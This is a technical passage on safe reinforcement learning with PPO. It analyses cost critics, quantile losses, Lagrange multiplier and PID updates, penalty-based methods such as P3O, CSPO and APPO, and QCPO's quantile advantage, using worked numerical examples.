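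If the critic's value estimate is wrong only for the state in which the agent chooses an action, the advantage estimates for all actions there are off by the same amount. This adds noise but does not, on average, favour one action over another. Errors in the values of the states that follow do favour some actions, because different actions lead to different states.

Suppose a robot makes a rare turn and collides 50 steps later, at a cost of 20. The cost critic still predicts 0 everywhere. Discounted at 0.99 per step, the turn should have a cost advantage of about 12, but GAE with τ = 0.95 gives it 20 × (0.99 × 0.95)⁵⁰, or about 0.9. If the reward advantage is 3 and λ is 0.5, the combined advantage is about +2.5 when it should be about −3, so PPO makes the turn more likely.

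With τ = 1, the whole 12 would reach the turn even with an untrained critic, but so would the randomness of every cost in between. Kim and colleagues measured this trade-off on a Safety Gym navigation task. Their algorithm is a trust-region method rather than PPO, but its critics use a trace decay in the same way. As they raised the trace decay, the policy violated the constraint less often but scored lower, which they attribute to less bias and more variance. A cost critic may therefore benefit from a higher trace decay than the reward critic.

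Kim and colleagues warn that a biased critic can make a policy either too risky or too cautious. Overestimated costs are probably harder to notice, because the policy avoids the region concerned and the error can persist without new data. When the critic underestimates the cost of a region, the policy goes there and collects the data that correct the prediction. Some methods train several cost critics and treat their disagreement as a warning.

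Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, show how far underestimating costs can push a policy past its limit. They learned the cost function from comparisons between trajectories. A standard preference model produced a roughly symmetric distribution of costs, but true costs usually have a heavy tail, because a robot that has just hit one obstacle is more likely to hit another. Policies trained on the symmetric model had true costs of 27, 42 and 51 on three navigation tasks with limits of 20, 35 and 40. With a model that pushed unsafe trajectories further into the tail, the costs were 18.5, 34.9 and 37.5. A cost critic trains on true costs, which can correct its errors, so these results are better evidence that an underestimate can lead a policy to exceed its limit than of how large the excess is likely to be.

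### A quantile needs a different loss

Even a perfectly accurate cost critic of the kind described so far predicts only the mean cost. If seven of ten episodes from the same starting state have a cost of 0 and the others have costs of 10, 20 and 60, a critic trained with squared error converges to the mean, 9, whichever quantile the constraint limits.

One shortcut is to learn the variance as well and assume a normal distribution. The ten costs have a standard deviation of about 18, so this assumption would put the 0.85-quantile at 28 instead of the actual 20 and give a 31% chance of a negative cost. Jung and colleagues tested a method that makes this assumption, and it missed the target outage probability on their harder tasks.

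Quantile regression assumes no particular shape. For a prediction q and an observed cost x, the loss is

- u · (x − q) if the cost is higher than predicted
- (1 − u) · (q − x) if it is lower

With u = 0.85, an underestimate is therefore 5.7 times as expensive as an overestimate of the same size. The totals over the ten episodes are:

| Prediction q | Squared error | Quantile loss, u = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
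| 0 | 4,100 | 76.5 |
| 9 | 3,290 | 63 |
| 10 | 3,300 | 61.5 |
| 20 | 4,500 | 56.5 |
| 60 | 29,300 | 76.5 |

The quantile loss is lowest at 20. Between 10 and 20, raising q by 1 adds 0.15 to the loss for each of the eight episodes with lower costs and subtracts 0.85 for each of the two with higher costs, so the loss falls by 0.5. Above 20, nine episodes have lower costs and only one has a higher cost, so the same step raises the loss by 0.5. These changes depend only on how many episodes have costs above or below q, so the minimum stays at 20 however high the worst episode's cost is.

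At u = 0.9 the two sides balance, so every prediction between 20 and 60 has the same loss. Ten episodes do not determine that quantile, and a critic trained on few samples can therefore predict quite different values from one run to the next.

### QCPO's critic

QCPO keeps the ordinary squared error for reward. For cost, its critic has 25 outputs, one for each of the quantile levels 0.02, 0.06, 0.10, ..., 0.98. An exponential function keeps every output positive. The output layer does not force these values into ascending order, so the predicted 0.94-quantile can exceed the predicted 0.98-quantile.

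The training target combines the cost of one step with the critic's own predictions for the next state. Each output at state s should match c + γq(s′), where q(s′) comes from a frozen copy of the critic. In standard quantile regression of this kind, the 25 predictions for the next state serve as 25 equally likely future costs, and the loss compares each output with all of them, 625 pairs per step. (The formula in the paper's appendix repeats one index and so pairs each level only with itself, but it sums over both indices and divides by 25², which suggests that all pairs are meant.)

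The plain quantile loss has a kink at zero error, where its gradient jumps from one constant to another. QCPO smooths it with the Huber quantile loss. For an error x, now defined as target minus prediction, this loss is

|u − 1{x < 0}| · L_κ(x)/κ

Here 1{x < 0} is 1 for a negative error and 0 otherwise, and L_κ(x) is x²/2 when |x| ≤ κ and κ(|x| − κ/2) when |x| is larger. This smoothing moves the minimum away from the quantile, but only slightly if κ is small. For the ten costs and u = 0.85, the minimum is at 19.6 with κ = 1. With κ above 60, every error counts quadratically and the minimum moves to 25.2. κ should therefore be small compared with the costs.

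Jung and colleagues add a second loss to the first:

½ · (average of the 25 outputs − C)²

where C is the discounted cost that the agent actually went on to incur from that state. The reasoning is that the mean of a distribution equals the average of its quantiles over all levels. The term also brings in observed totals, which the one-step targets lack. Kim and colleagues identify such one-step targets as a source of bias, and their own critic mixes targets of many lengths instead.

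However, the average over 25 levels only approximates the average over all levels. For the ten costs, the correct outputs are eighteen 0s, two 10s, three 20s and two 60s, which average 8, while the observed mean is 9. The squared error therefore pushes all 25 outputs upwards even when they are all correct, and training ends in a compromise between the two losses.

The conflict is worse for rare disasters. If 1% of episodes cost 1,000 and the rest cost nothing, every quantile up to 0.98 is 0, so the quantile loss is lowest when all 25 outputs are 0, even though the observed mean is 10. The disasters affect the outputs only through the squared error, which pushes all 25 up equally and so raises the predicted cost of ordinary episodes instead of distinguishing the rare ones. To compute the quantile advantage, QCPO fits a Weibull curve to its top eight outputs. The curve extends past 0.98, but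 it can only continue the trend of the outputs below.

Jung and colleagues tested outage targets down to 0.02, which corresponds to the critic's top level. QCPO met that target on both tasks they tried, though it seemed to need more training than for targets of 0.1 and above. This is plausible because QCPO collects only 12,000 steps per batch, about 12 full episodes, so an event with a 2% chance per episode appears in only about one batch in five. Adding an output for the 0.999-quantile would be easy, but an event that rare would appear in about one batch in eighty.

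## Adding a limit on average cost to the clipped loss

With a reward critic and a cost critic, every action in a batch has two advantages, which the policy loss has to combine. PPO-Lagrangian sets the trade-off between them with a single number, the Lagrange multiplier λ, which increases during training while the average cost is above the limit and decreases while it is below. The method adds only a cost critic and a few lines of code to PPO, and it is a common baseline for later methods.

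### From the constraint to a weight on cost

The problem is to maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, and its Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

For a policy that exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, so L falls without bound as λ grows. For a policy within the limit, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals J(π). The best feasible policy is therefore the one whose lowest L over λ is highest. Algorithms search for it by alternating between improving the policy with λ fixed and adjusting λ.

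When λ is fixed, λd is a constant, so the policy's gradient is the gradient of J − λJ_c. PPO gets this gradient by weighting each action by A_r − λA_c. The limit d affects the policy only through λ.

Suppose a policy chooses between a fast route that costs 30 and a slow route that costs 0, the limit on average cost is 15, and the fast route earns 6 more reward. If the policy takes the fast route with probability p, L is p(6 − 30λ) plus terms that do not depend on p. The best policy always takes the fast route when λ is below 0.2 and the slow route when λ is above 0.2, so its average cost is either 30 or 0. At exactly 0.2, every p is equally good, including 1/2, which earns the most reward within the limit. The right λ is therefore the exchange rate between reward and cost, 6/30, but no fixed λ makes the policy settle at an average cost of 15. Training has to hold the cost there by adjusting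 λ while the policy is between the two extremes.

### One clipped term or two

The simplest code computes a combined advantage A = A_r − λA_c and puts it into the ordinary clipped surrogate:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The alternative is to clip reward and cost separately, as Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, do with a minimum for reward and a maximum for cost. Writing clip(ρ) for the clipped ratio, the objective is

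min(ρA_r, clip(ρ) · A_r) − λ · max(ρA_c, clip(ρ) · A_c)

This takes the lower of two estimates for reward and the higher of two for cost, so it is pessimistic about both.

Suppose an action has ratio ρ = 1.3, reward advantage 2 and cost advantage 1, with ε = 0.2 and λ = 1. The combined advantage is 1, so the combined form gives min(1.3, 1.2) = 1.2 and its gradient is zero. The separate form gives min(2.6, 2.4) − max(1.3, 1.2) = 1.1. Its reward part is flat, but its cost part still lowers the objective by 1 for each unit increase in ρ, so the gradient pushes the ratio back towards 1.2. Below 1.2, the reward part has a nonzero gradient again and pushes the ratio up.

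The table adds three cases and a faulty version that also uses a minimum for cost. Each cell gives the objective and its slope in ρ.

| A_r | A_c | Ratio | Combined | Separate | Minimum copied to cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.2, slope 0 | 1.1, slope −1 | 1.2, slope 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7, slope 1 | 0.6, slope 2 | 0.7, slope 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.3 | −1.3, slope −1 | −1.4, slope −2 | −1.2, slope 0 |
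| 1 | 2 | 0.7 | −0.8, slope 0 | −0.9, slope 1 | −0.7, slope −1 |

The separate form is never larger than the combined form. To see why, note that −λ · max(x, y) = min(−λx, −λy) for λ ≥ 0, so the separate form is a sum of two minimums:

min(ρA_r, clip(ρ)A_r) + min(−λρA_c, −λ clip(ρ)A_c)

The first minimum is at most ρA_r and the second at most −λρA_c, so their sum is at most ρA. The clipped terms similarly bound the sum by clip(ρ)A, so it is at most the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ)A, which is the combined form. The two forms are equal inside the clipping interval. They are also equal outside it if A_r and A_c have opposite signs, because the same change in the action's probability then improves both reward and cost. They differ only outside the interval when A_r and A_c have the same sign, meaning the action is both rewarding and costly, or neither. The gap is then the distance from ρ to the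 interval times the smaller of |A_r| and λ|A_c|.

Copying the minimum to the cost term makes the objective optimistic about cost instead of pessimistic. In the third row, the action is bad on balance and has become 30% more likely, but the faulty objective is flat, so it does not correct the increase. In the fourth row, the action is already 30% less likely, and the faulty objective keeps pushing it down without a clip. The mistake is easy to miss because the faulty version agrees exactly with the combined form in the first two rows. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the clipped cost with a minimum and then subtracts it from the clipped reward. Code can differ from a printed formula, but a correct implementation of this one requires changing the minimum to a maximum.

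The combined form is adequate for plain PPO-Lagrangian and easier to implement correctly. The separate form restrains updates more strongly where reward and cost conflict. It is also necessary when the penalty depends on the predicted total cost, because the combined form never computes the cost separately.

### Keeping reward and cost on comparable scales

PPO code usually divides the advantages in a batch by their standard deviation. If it does this for reward and cost separately, the weight that a given λ puts on cost relative to reward changes from batch to batch. Suppose the reward advantages have a standard deviation of 2 and the cost advantages 0.1. The combined advantage is then A_r/2 − λA_c/0.1, which equals (A_r − 20λA_c)/2, so a λ of 1 has the effect of 20. If collisions become more frequent and the standard deviation of the cost advantages rises to 0.4, the same λ has the effect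 of only 5. The weight on cost has dropped by three quarters as costs have become more common, and λ needs several batches to rise enough to make up for it. In a batch without any costs, the cost advantages contain only the critic's errors, which the division enlarges to the same scale as the reward advantages.

It is safer to compute A_r − λA_c first and normalise the result once, because this divides both parts by the same number. With separate clipping, the code can subtract the mean from each set of advantages and divide both by the reward's standard deviation.

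Another approach is to rescale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) do in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. Reward and cost then have equal weight at λ = 1, whatever their units. When they scaled the rewards of a simple navigation task by 0.1, 1 and 10, the curves for cost and return were nearly identical with this correction. Without it, the three runs behaved very differently, because the suitable λ changes in proportion to the reward scale.

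The size of λ also affects the length of the update. At λ = 9, the gradient of J − λJ_c can be many times longer than the gradient of J alone, and Stooke and colleagues warn that such large steps destabilise learning. They divide the objective by 1 + λ, which gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), or 0.1 and 0.9 when λ = 9. Dividing by a positive constant does not change which policy is best for that λ, but here it slows reward learning to a tenth of its normal speed. A multiplier that stays too high for long therefore wastes training time as well as reward.

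### Why the multiplier overshoots

After each batch, PPO-Lagrangian compares the measured average cost with the limit and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I · (J_c − d))

This is gradient descent on L with respect to λ, with step size K_I. Because λ adds up all past excesses, it rises slowly when the cost first crosses the limit and falls slowly afterwards.

A toy model shows the consequence. Let d = 25 and K_I = 0.02, and suppose each policy update changes the average cost by 10 · (1 − λ). Training for reward then raises the cost by 10 per batch when λ = 0, and the cost does not change when λ = 1. The cost starts at 5 and λ at 0. The two right-hand columns show the same model with a proportional term, explained below.

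| Batch | Cost, plain update | λ | Cost, with proportional term | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.0 | 0 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 35.0 | 0.20 | 35.0 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 47.4 | 1.01 | 36.9 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 42.8 | 1.81 | 30.7 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 24.6 | 2.00 | 26.0 | 1.12 |
| 13 | 2.5 | 0.98 | 24.1 | 0.99 |
| 17 | 25.6 | 0.01 | 24.8 | 0.99 |

With the plain update, the cost climbs to almost twice the limit of 25 before λ reaches 1, the value that would hold the cost at the limit. By the time the cost is back at 25, λ has risen to 2, so the cost keeps falling to 2.5, and presumably most of the reward is lost too. The cycle starts again by batch 17. λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does, when the cost falls back to the limit. Stooke and colleagues observed the same lag in real training runs.

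In this model, the cost averages 25.0 over one full cycle, so a report of the average over training would show the constraint met exactly. But the policy has a cost of 47 at batch 6 and 2.5 at batch 13, so the cost of the final policy depends on when training stops.

A larger K_I shortens the cycle but makes λ very sensitive to noise, while a smaller K_I makes violations last longer. Proofs that Lagrangian methods converge generally assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that this allows many unsafe policies before convergence. Belouadah and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian often became too cautious when λ started high, and often exceeded the limit for a long time or oscillated when λ started low.

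### PID control of the multiplier

Control engineers have a standard remedy for this kind of oscillation. They call a rule that adds up past errors integral control, and usually combine it with a proportional term, which depends on the current error, and a derivative term, which depends on how fast the error is changing. PID-Lagrangian PPO, the method of Stooke and colleagues, applies all three to λ. After each batch it computes

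- the excess Δ = J_c − d
- the sum I ← max(0, I + Δ)
- the rise ∂ = max(0, J_c − previous J_c)

and sets

λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂)

With K_P = K_D = 0 this is the ordinary multiplier, apart from its starting value.

The proportional term raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the limit, and this increase disappears as soon as the cost returns to the limit. In the toy model, K_P = 0.05 cuts the peak cost from 47 to 38, and from batch 10 onwards the cost stays within 1 of the limit. The integral term is still needed to hold λ at 1 when the cost is at the limit, because the proportional term is zero there. The derivative term reacts to a rising cost even below the limit. With K_D = 0.05 added, λ is already 0.5 when the cost reaches 25, and the peak falls to 35. Because ∂ cannot be negative, a falling cost never reduces λ through this term.

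Stooke and colleagues explain the benefit with a continuous-time model in which the policy's weights move like a mass on a spring. The integral term acts as the force that pulls the system back to the constraint. The proportional term adds friction in the direction in which the cost changes fastest, which can only increase the damping. They tuned the three coefficients by hand and left the theory of how to choose them to later work.

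The proportional and derivative terms both amplify noise. If the estimated cost jumps by 5 from one batch to the next by chance, the proportional term moves λ by 5 when K_P = 1. Stooke and colleagues therefore smooth both terms. The integral term can grow so large during a long violation that it keeps λ too high long after the violation ends. BCPPO, the PPO variant of Hou and colleagues for rare high costs, includes a correction for this.

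Stooke and colleagues tested the method on Safety Gym, the benchmark that Ray, Achiam and Amodei published in 2019. Its robots range from a simple point to Doggo, a quadruped with twelve joints. In each episode of 1,000 steps, the robot moves to a series of goals in an arena with randomly placed hazards, many of them on the direct path. The original benchmark results did much to establish PPO-Lagrangian, because simple Lagrangian methods performed as well as or better than constrained policy optimization (CPO), a more complicated method that limits the KL divergence of each update. The comparison covers only algorithms from that time, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

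For the PID experiments, the measure of safety was the total excess over the limit during training, summed over all policy updates. This counts violations that a final average would hide. The main results were:

- On four tasks, with four runs per setting, adding K_P = 0.25 or 1 reduced the total excess for all K_I below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated.
- On a Doggo task with a limit of 50, K_P removed most of the oscillation for K_I above 0.0001, while returns stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. The usable range of K_I therefore covers about three orders of magnitude.
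- On a Doggo task with a limit of 200, a plain multiplier with K_I = 0.1 also suppressed the oscillation, but the final return was lower than with K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term. The weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), kept jumping between its extremes, so for much of the time the policy learned almost nothing about reward.
- On the same task, the derivative term removed the overshoot both with and without a proportional term.

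In 2026 experiments, Belouadah and colleagues independently tested the PID method on nine tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs per task. When the cost exceeded the limit, the PID method brought it back below the limit sooner than PPO-Lagrangian did on seven tasks. It also achieved higher returns on two running tasks, with 2,798 against 1,841 on HalfCheetah and 1,579 against 607 on Hopper. All average costs on these two tasks were between 21 and 25.

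It did badly on the navigation tasks. On PointGoal its return was 6.4, against 21.8 for PPO-Lagrangian, and on PointButton it was 1.4 against 9.1, although both methods had costs close to the limit. Tuning is a likely reason, because returns are in the thousands on the running tasks and in the tens on the navigation tasks, and Stooke and colleagues had shown that suitable coefficients change with the scale of the reward. Their method needs new coefficients, or their gradient scaling, when that scale changes.

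### Penalties that replace or supplement the multiplier

A penalty can respond to the predicted cost during an update, whereas λ stays fixed until the batch is finished. The prediction, in the notation of Belouadah and colleagues, is

g = J_c(π_old) − d + L_C / (1 − γ)

where J_c(π_old) is the measured cost of the old policy and L_C the batch average of the clipped cost term with the maximum. With γ = 0.99, an average cost advantage of 0.05 predicts a rise of 5 in discounted cost. The formula only works if the cost advantages are in units of cost, so dividing them by their standard deviation would make g meaningless.

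This section compares five treatments of g. P3O (penalized proximal policy optimization, 2022) drops the multiplier and penalises any excess over the limit at a fixed rate κ. PPO-EAL and CSPO, both from 2026, keep the multiplier and add a squared penalty above the limit. APPO (augmented proximal policy optimization, 2023) uses a squared penalty that starts below the limit. IPO (interior-point policy optimization, 2020) uses a logarithmic penalty that tends to infinity as the cost approaches the limit. The last three columns of the table give the weight on the cost gradient when the limit d is 25 and the predicted cost is 20, 24 or 30. These weights assume λ = 1, κ = 20, b = 0.2 and t = 10, and leave out constant factors of 1 − γ.

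| Method | Penalty | At 20 | At 24 | At 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | λg | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P3O | κ · max(0, g) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| PPO-EAL, CSPO | λg + (b/2) · max(0, g)² | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| APPO | (max(0, λ + bg)² − λ²) / 2b | 0 | 0.8 | 2 |
| IPO | −(1/t) · log(−g) | 0.02 | 0.1 | undefined |

The hinge, max(0, g), makes P3O equivalent to ordinary PPO as long as the predicted cost is below the limit. Above the limit, cost gets the full weight κ. If κ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier, the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one, because exceeding the limit then never improves the penalised objective. In the two-route example, any κ above 0.2 is enough. On a real task nobody knows the optimal multiplier in advance, so users choose a large κ. The gradient then ignores cost below the limit and follows it almost entirely above the limit.

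*PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of P3O with normalised costs against other methods on four simulated robots, and found it overcautious on two of them. A robot arm had to keep its joint speeds within bounds on all but 0.1% of samples. P3O exceeded the bounds on only 0.003%, but its reward was somewhat lower than that of the best methods. On a quadruped with three such limits, P3O earned a reward of 25.7, against 27.1 for PPO-Lagrangian, and still slightly exceeded the limit on joint speed. Belouadah and colleagues found that P3O earned about twice as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian on Hopper, where PPO-Lagrangian's results varied widely from run to run.

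**PPO-EAL.** The squared penalty of Ding and colleagues has the derivative b · max(0, g), so the total weight on cost is λ + b · max(0, g). The second term is very nearly proportional control, but it acts only above the limit and adjusts during the update. Ding and colleagues also add k_d times the latest change in cost to each multiplier update, which they call momentum. As long as λ stays above 0, these additions sum to k_d times the total change in cost since training began. In the terms of Stooke and colleagues, this is also proportional control, although Ding and colleagues describe it as a derivative correction.

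The policy loss that Ding and colleagues print squares L_C, which is computed from normalised cost advantages, whereas their theory squares the excess g. At the start of an update all ratios are 1 and normalised advantages average 0, so L_C is 0 and the squared term has no gradient, however far the policy is above the limit. The term takes effect only if the update raises L_C above 0. (The printed formulas also reverse the sign of the reward term, evidently by mistake.) A theorem shows that the method has the right solutions if the coefficient b is large enough, but in the experiments b only equalled the multiplier's step size. When Ding and colleagues raised b to 50 or 100 times that value, the quadruped broke one of its limits.

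In the main comparison on the quadruped, PPO-EAL met all three limits and earned a reward of 27.5, or 27.6 with momentum, against 27.1 for PPO-Lagrangian. Those figures come from one random seed. Without momentum, PPO-EAL clearly met every limit on only that seed out of five. With momentum, it met every limit on two seeds, failed on two and was borderline on one. The average over the five seeds was within all the limits, but a robot runs a single policy, and two of these five policies would have been unsafe by the designers' standard.

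The most practical test was assembling gears with a real robot arm. Training limited the contact force to 15 newtons on all but 0.2% of samples. In 20 trials, PPO-EAL succeeded in 80% and ordinary PPO in 30%. In successful trials, the average peak force was 53 newtons with PPO, 29 with PPO-EAL and 22 with PPO-EAL plus momentum. All three exceed 15 newtons, but a limit on how often the force is too high does not cap the peak, and a policy can also behave differently outside the simulator. The only baseline was unconstrained PPO, so these trials show that a constraint helps but not whether PPO-EAL is better than PPO-Lagrangian.

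**CSPO.** Belouadah and colleagues adapt the strength of the squared penalty to how sensitive the cost is to the policy's weights. Their loss is

−L_R + λg + (α/2) · w · max(0, g)², with w = 1 / (‖∇g‖² + a small constant)

where L_R is the clipped reward term and ‖∇g‖ the length of the gradient of g at the start of the update. The reasoning is geometric. If g were linear in the weights, the shortest step back to the limit would have length g/‖∇g‖. An excess of 10 needs a step of 2 if the gradient has length 5, but only 0.2 if it has length 50. The gradient of the squared penalty equals α times that shortest step. A fixed penalty would push hardest where the cost is most sensitive, and so overshoot there.

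In practice, the optimiser rescales the step, and the code clips w and averages it over time, so the step does not go exactly a fraction α of the way back. The supplementary algorithm also omits the factor 1/(1 − γ) when it computes w. At γ = 0.99, this makes w up to 10,000 times larger before clipping.

The penalty and its gradient are zero when the average cost is within the limit, so adding the penalty does not change the constrained problem's solutions. Belouadah and colleagues also prove that a small enough gradient step reduces any violation larger than a threshold proportional to 1/α. Reducing smaller violations depends on λ.

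The tests ran for ten million time steps on each of nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs per method. Here are the returns on six of the tasks, with the average cost in brackets. The cost limit was 25.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | APPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.8 (22.0) | 23.1 (24.3) | 23.8 (23.7) |
| PointButton | 9.1 (24.1) | 9.0 (25.2) | 10.2 (24.4) |
| CarGoal | 27.7 (26.8) | 26.0 (25.0) | 27.1 (24.0) |
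| Ant | 3,134 (24.3) | 2,961 (24.5) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 (24.6) | 1,771 (23.1) | 2,008 (15.5) |
| Hopper | 607 (22.6) | 1,230 (23.6) | 1,692 (7.1) |

CSPO has the most consistent record of the three, though most of its leads are small. On CarGoal, it ranks first among safe methods only because PPO-Lagrangian is excluded for a cost of 26.8, and the confidence interval for that cost includes the limit of 25. On HalfCheetah, several methods outside the table did better while staying within the limit, including PID-Lagrangian PPO and FOCOPS, which limits KL divergence with less computation than CPO. CSPO also used a different α for navigation (0.3) and running (0.85), while P3O, APPO and IPO each used the same penalty coefficients on every task.

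CSPO's clearest gain is in how quickly it returns below the cost limit after exceeding it. This took 3.1 epochs on average on PointGoal and 5.2 on Ant, compared with 7.1 and 14.0 for PPO-Lagrangian. APPO was faster still on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, so a squared penalty accounts for much of the improvement even without the sensitivity weight. Running CSPO with w fixed at 1 would isolate the effect of that weight better than comparing CSPO with APPO, which differs in other ways too.

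### Penalties that start before the limit

A preemptive penalty starts before the predicted cost reaches the limit, whereas a hinge applies only above it. With λ = 1 and b = 0.2, APPO's weight on cost rises steadily from 0 at a cost of 20 to 1 at the limit of 25 and 2 at a cost of 30. Below the limit, APPO is more lenient than PPO-Lagrangian, which keeps a weight of 1. On Ding and colleagues' quadruped, APPO exceeded two of the three limits.

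IPO's logarithm is stricter in principle. Its weight on cost is 1/(t · (d − J_c)). With t = 10 and a limit of d = 25, the weight is 0.02 at a cost of 20, 1 at 24.9 and infinite at 25. A policy that starts within the limit could never cross it if the costs were known exactly and each update were small enough. The resulting policy is slightly suboptimal, and its cost settles 1/(t · λ*) below the limit, where λ* is the optimal multiplier.

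PPO meets neither condition, because it estimates costs from a few episodes and takes large steps. If the estimated cost is 26, the logarithm is undefined, and the code needs another rule to bring the cost down. In Belouadah and colleagues' experiments, IPO finished above the limit on eight of nine tasks, with an average cost of 34.7 on one of them.

A simple safety margin avoids the singularity. For example, a designer can train PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 20 when the real limit is 25, which leaves room for noise and moderate overshoot. The average cost then breaks the real limit only if it exceeds its target by more than a quarter, though single episodes can still exceed 25.

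## Limiting a quantile of cost: how QCPO changes the advantage

A safety margin on the average cost makes costly episodes rarer, but the designer can't tell from it how rare they will be. A limit on a quantile of cost caps how often an episode's cost can exceed a chosen threshold. Jung and colleagues designed QCPO to enforce such a limit. It keeps PPO's clipped loss but replaces the cost advantage with a quantile advantage. The derivation uses several approximations, some of which are less accurate than they appear.

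### Why the policy gradient theorem does not cover quantiles

PPO-Lagrangian can split the average cost among individual actions because the expected cost from a state is the average of the expected costs after each action, weighted by the probability that the policy chooses that action. The policy gradient theorem, which justifies weighting each action by its advantage, depends on this property.

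Quantiles don't combine in this way. Suppose one action leads to a cost of 20 in 8% of episodes, another does so in 16%, and the cost is 0 in all other episodes. The mean costs are 1.6 and 3.2, and the 0.9-quantiles are 0 and 20. A policy that chooses each action half the time has a mean cost of 2.4, halfway between the two means. Its cost is 20 in 12% of episodes, so its 0.9-quantile is 20 rather than the halfway value of 10. If it chooses the first action 80% of the time, the cost is 20 in only 9.6% of episodes and the 0.9-quantile drops to 0.

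The obvious substitute for the cost advantage is c + γq(s′) − q(s), where q(s) is the u-quantile of the discounted cost from state s onwards and s′ is the next state. Jung and colleagues point out that this doesn't give the gradient of the quantile. They look instead for an additional cost c̃ that satisfies

q(s₀) = E[(c₀ + c̃₀) + γ(c₁ + c̃₁) + γ²(c₂ + c̃₂) + …]

If c̃ did not depend on the policy, the quantile would be the expected value of an ordinary discounted sum, and the theorem would apply to it.

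### A weighted relation between successive quantiles

The search for c̃ starts with a relation between the quantile in one state and the quantile in the next. Let F_s(x) be the probability that the discounted cost from s is at most x, and let p_s be its density, which is the slope of F_s. If an action costs c and leads to s′, the total from s lands exactly on q(s) when the rest of the episode costs

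y = (q(s) − c) / γ

The derivation has three steps:

1. The total from s is at most q(s) with probability u. That probability is also the average of F_{s′}(y) over actions and next states, so u − F_{s′}(y) averages to zero.
2. By definition, F_{s′} equals u at q(s′). If F_{s′} is nearly straight between y and q(s′), then u − F_{s′}(y) is close to p_{s′}(y) · (q(s′) − y).
3. This product must therefore also average to roughly zero. Rescaling it gives

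E[μ · (c + γq(s′) − q(s))] ≈ 0, with μ = p_{s′}(y) / (γ · p_s(q(s)))

The bracket is a temporal-difference error, like the δ in generalised advantage estimation. For mean costs, the relation holds exactly with a weight of 1 on every transition.

By Bayes' rule, the weight μ is how often a transition occurs in episodes whose cost equals the quantile, divided by how often it occurs overall. The weights average to 1. If the policy turns left in 20% of all visits to a state but in 30% of the visits after which the cost equals the quantile, turning left has a weight of 1.5.

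Suppose a policy chooses between routes A and B with equal probability, with no discounting and no immediate cost. The cost that follows has an exponential distribution with mean 4 on A and 6 on B. Its 0.9-quantile is 9.2 on A, 13.8 on B and 11.6 for the policy as a whole. Of the episodes that cost about 11.6, 36% took A and 64% took B, so the weights are 0.73 and 1.27. The weighted average of the two routes' quantiles is 12.1, which is 0.5 too high.

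This error usually makes the weighted average too high. Beyond the most common costs, the density usually falls as cost rises, so F_{s′} is concave there and lies below its tangent line. Step 2 then overestimates u − F_{s′}(y) for every transition, so the weighted average can't be lower than the true quantile.

### From the weight to the additional cost

Jung and colleagues first read the relation as a statement about a distorted policy, which takes each action with probability π(a|s) · μ. The quantile is approximately the mean cost of this distorted policy, which takes actions as often as the real policy does in episodes that reach the quantile. This is elegant but inconvenient, because the distortion depends on the real policy in a complicated way. They therefore keep the real policy and move the weight into the cost:

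c̃ = (μ − 1) · (c + γq(s′))

Adding c̃ to c + γq(s′) gives μ · (c + γq(s′)), whose average is approximately q(s). Applying this from the first step to the last gives the desired sum.

However, c̃ still depends on the policy, through both the quantiles and the densities. Jung and colleagues fix it at its value for the old policy, as PPO does with its advantages, which adds an error that grows with the KL divergence between the policies. The resulting advantage is

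c + c̃ + γq(s′) − q(s) = μ · (c + γq(s′)) − q(s)

QCPO uses a different one:

μ · (c + γq(s′) − q(s))

Jung and colleagues justify the swap by showing that both expressions have the same average over the old policy's actions. This is a weak reason, because any correct advantage averages to zero. Equal averages don't show that the expressions rank individual actions the same way. For a given action, they differ by (μ − 1) · q(s).

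Route A's cost exceeds 11.6 in 5.5% of episodes and route B's in 14.5%. If the policy chooses A with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, its cost quantile falls from 11.59 to 11.12, a change of −0.48. Each candidate advantage predicts a change of 0.1 times the difference between its values for A and B.

| Advantage | Route A | Route B | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the additional cost | −4.90 | 6.00 | −1.09 |
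| Weighted error, as in QCPO | −1.73 | 2.83 | −0.46 |
| Error without a weight | −2.38 | 2.22 | −0.46 |

The version with the additional cost predicts more than twice the actual change because it treats the weights as fixed, although they change with the policy. Holding c̃ fixed may distort the quantile's gradient, which PPO uses, even if the estimate of the quantile is nearly correct. Switching to the weighted error corrects most of this distortion.

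The unweighted error does just as well here. With means of 2 and 8 instead of 4 and 6, it does better. The actual fall is then 1.7, and the unweighted error predicts 1.4 while the weighted error predicts 1.1. Two invented examples can't show whether the weight is useful on a robot. The experiments by Jung and colleagues don't show this either, because they did not test QCPO without the weight.

### The assumptions, and episodes that cost nothing

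The theorems rest on five assumptions:

- The distribution function F_s is strictly increasing from 0 upwards and has a continuous slope in every state.
- One step changes the quantile by a bounded amount. A constant R limits the distance between y and q(s′), and a similar distance in the current state.
- F_s is nearly straight within R of the quantile. Its average slope there differs from the density at the quantile by at most a factor of 1/(1 − ζ) or 1/(1 + ζ), for some small ζ below 1/2.
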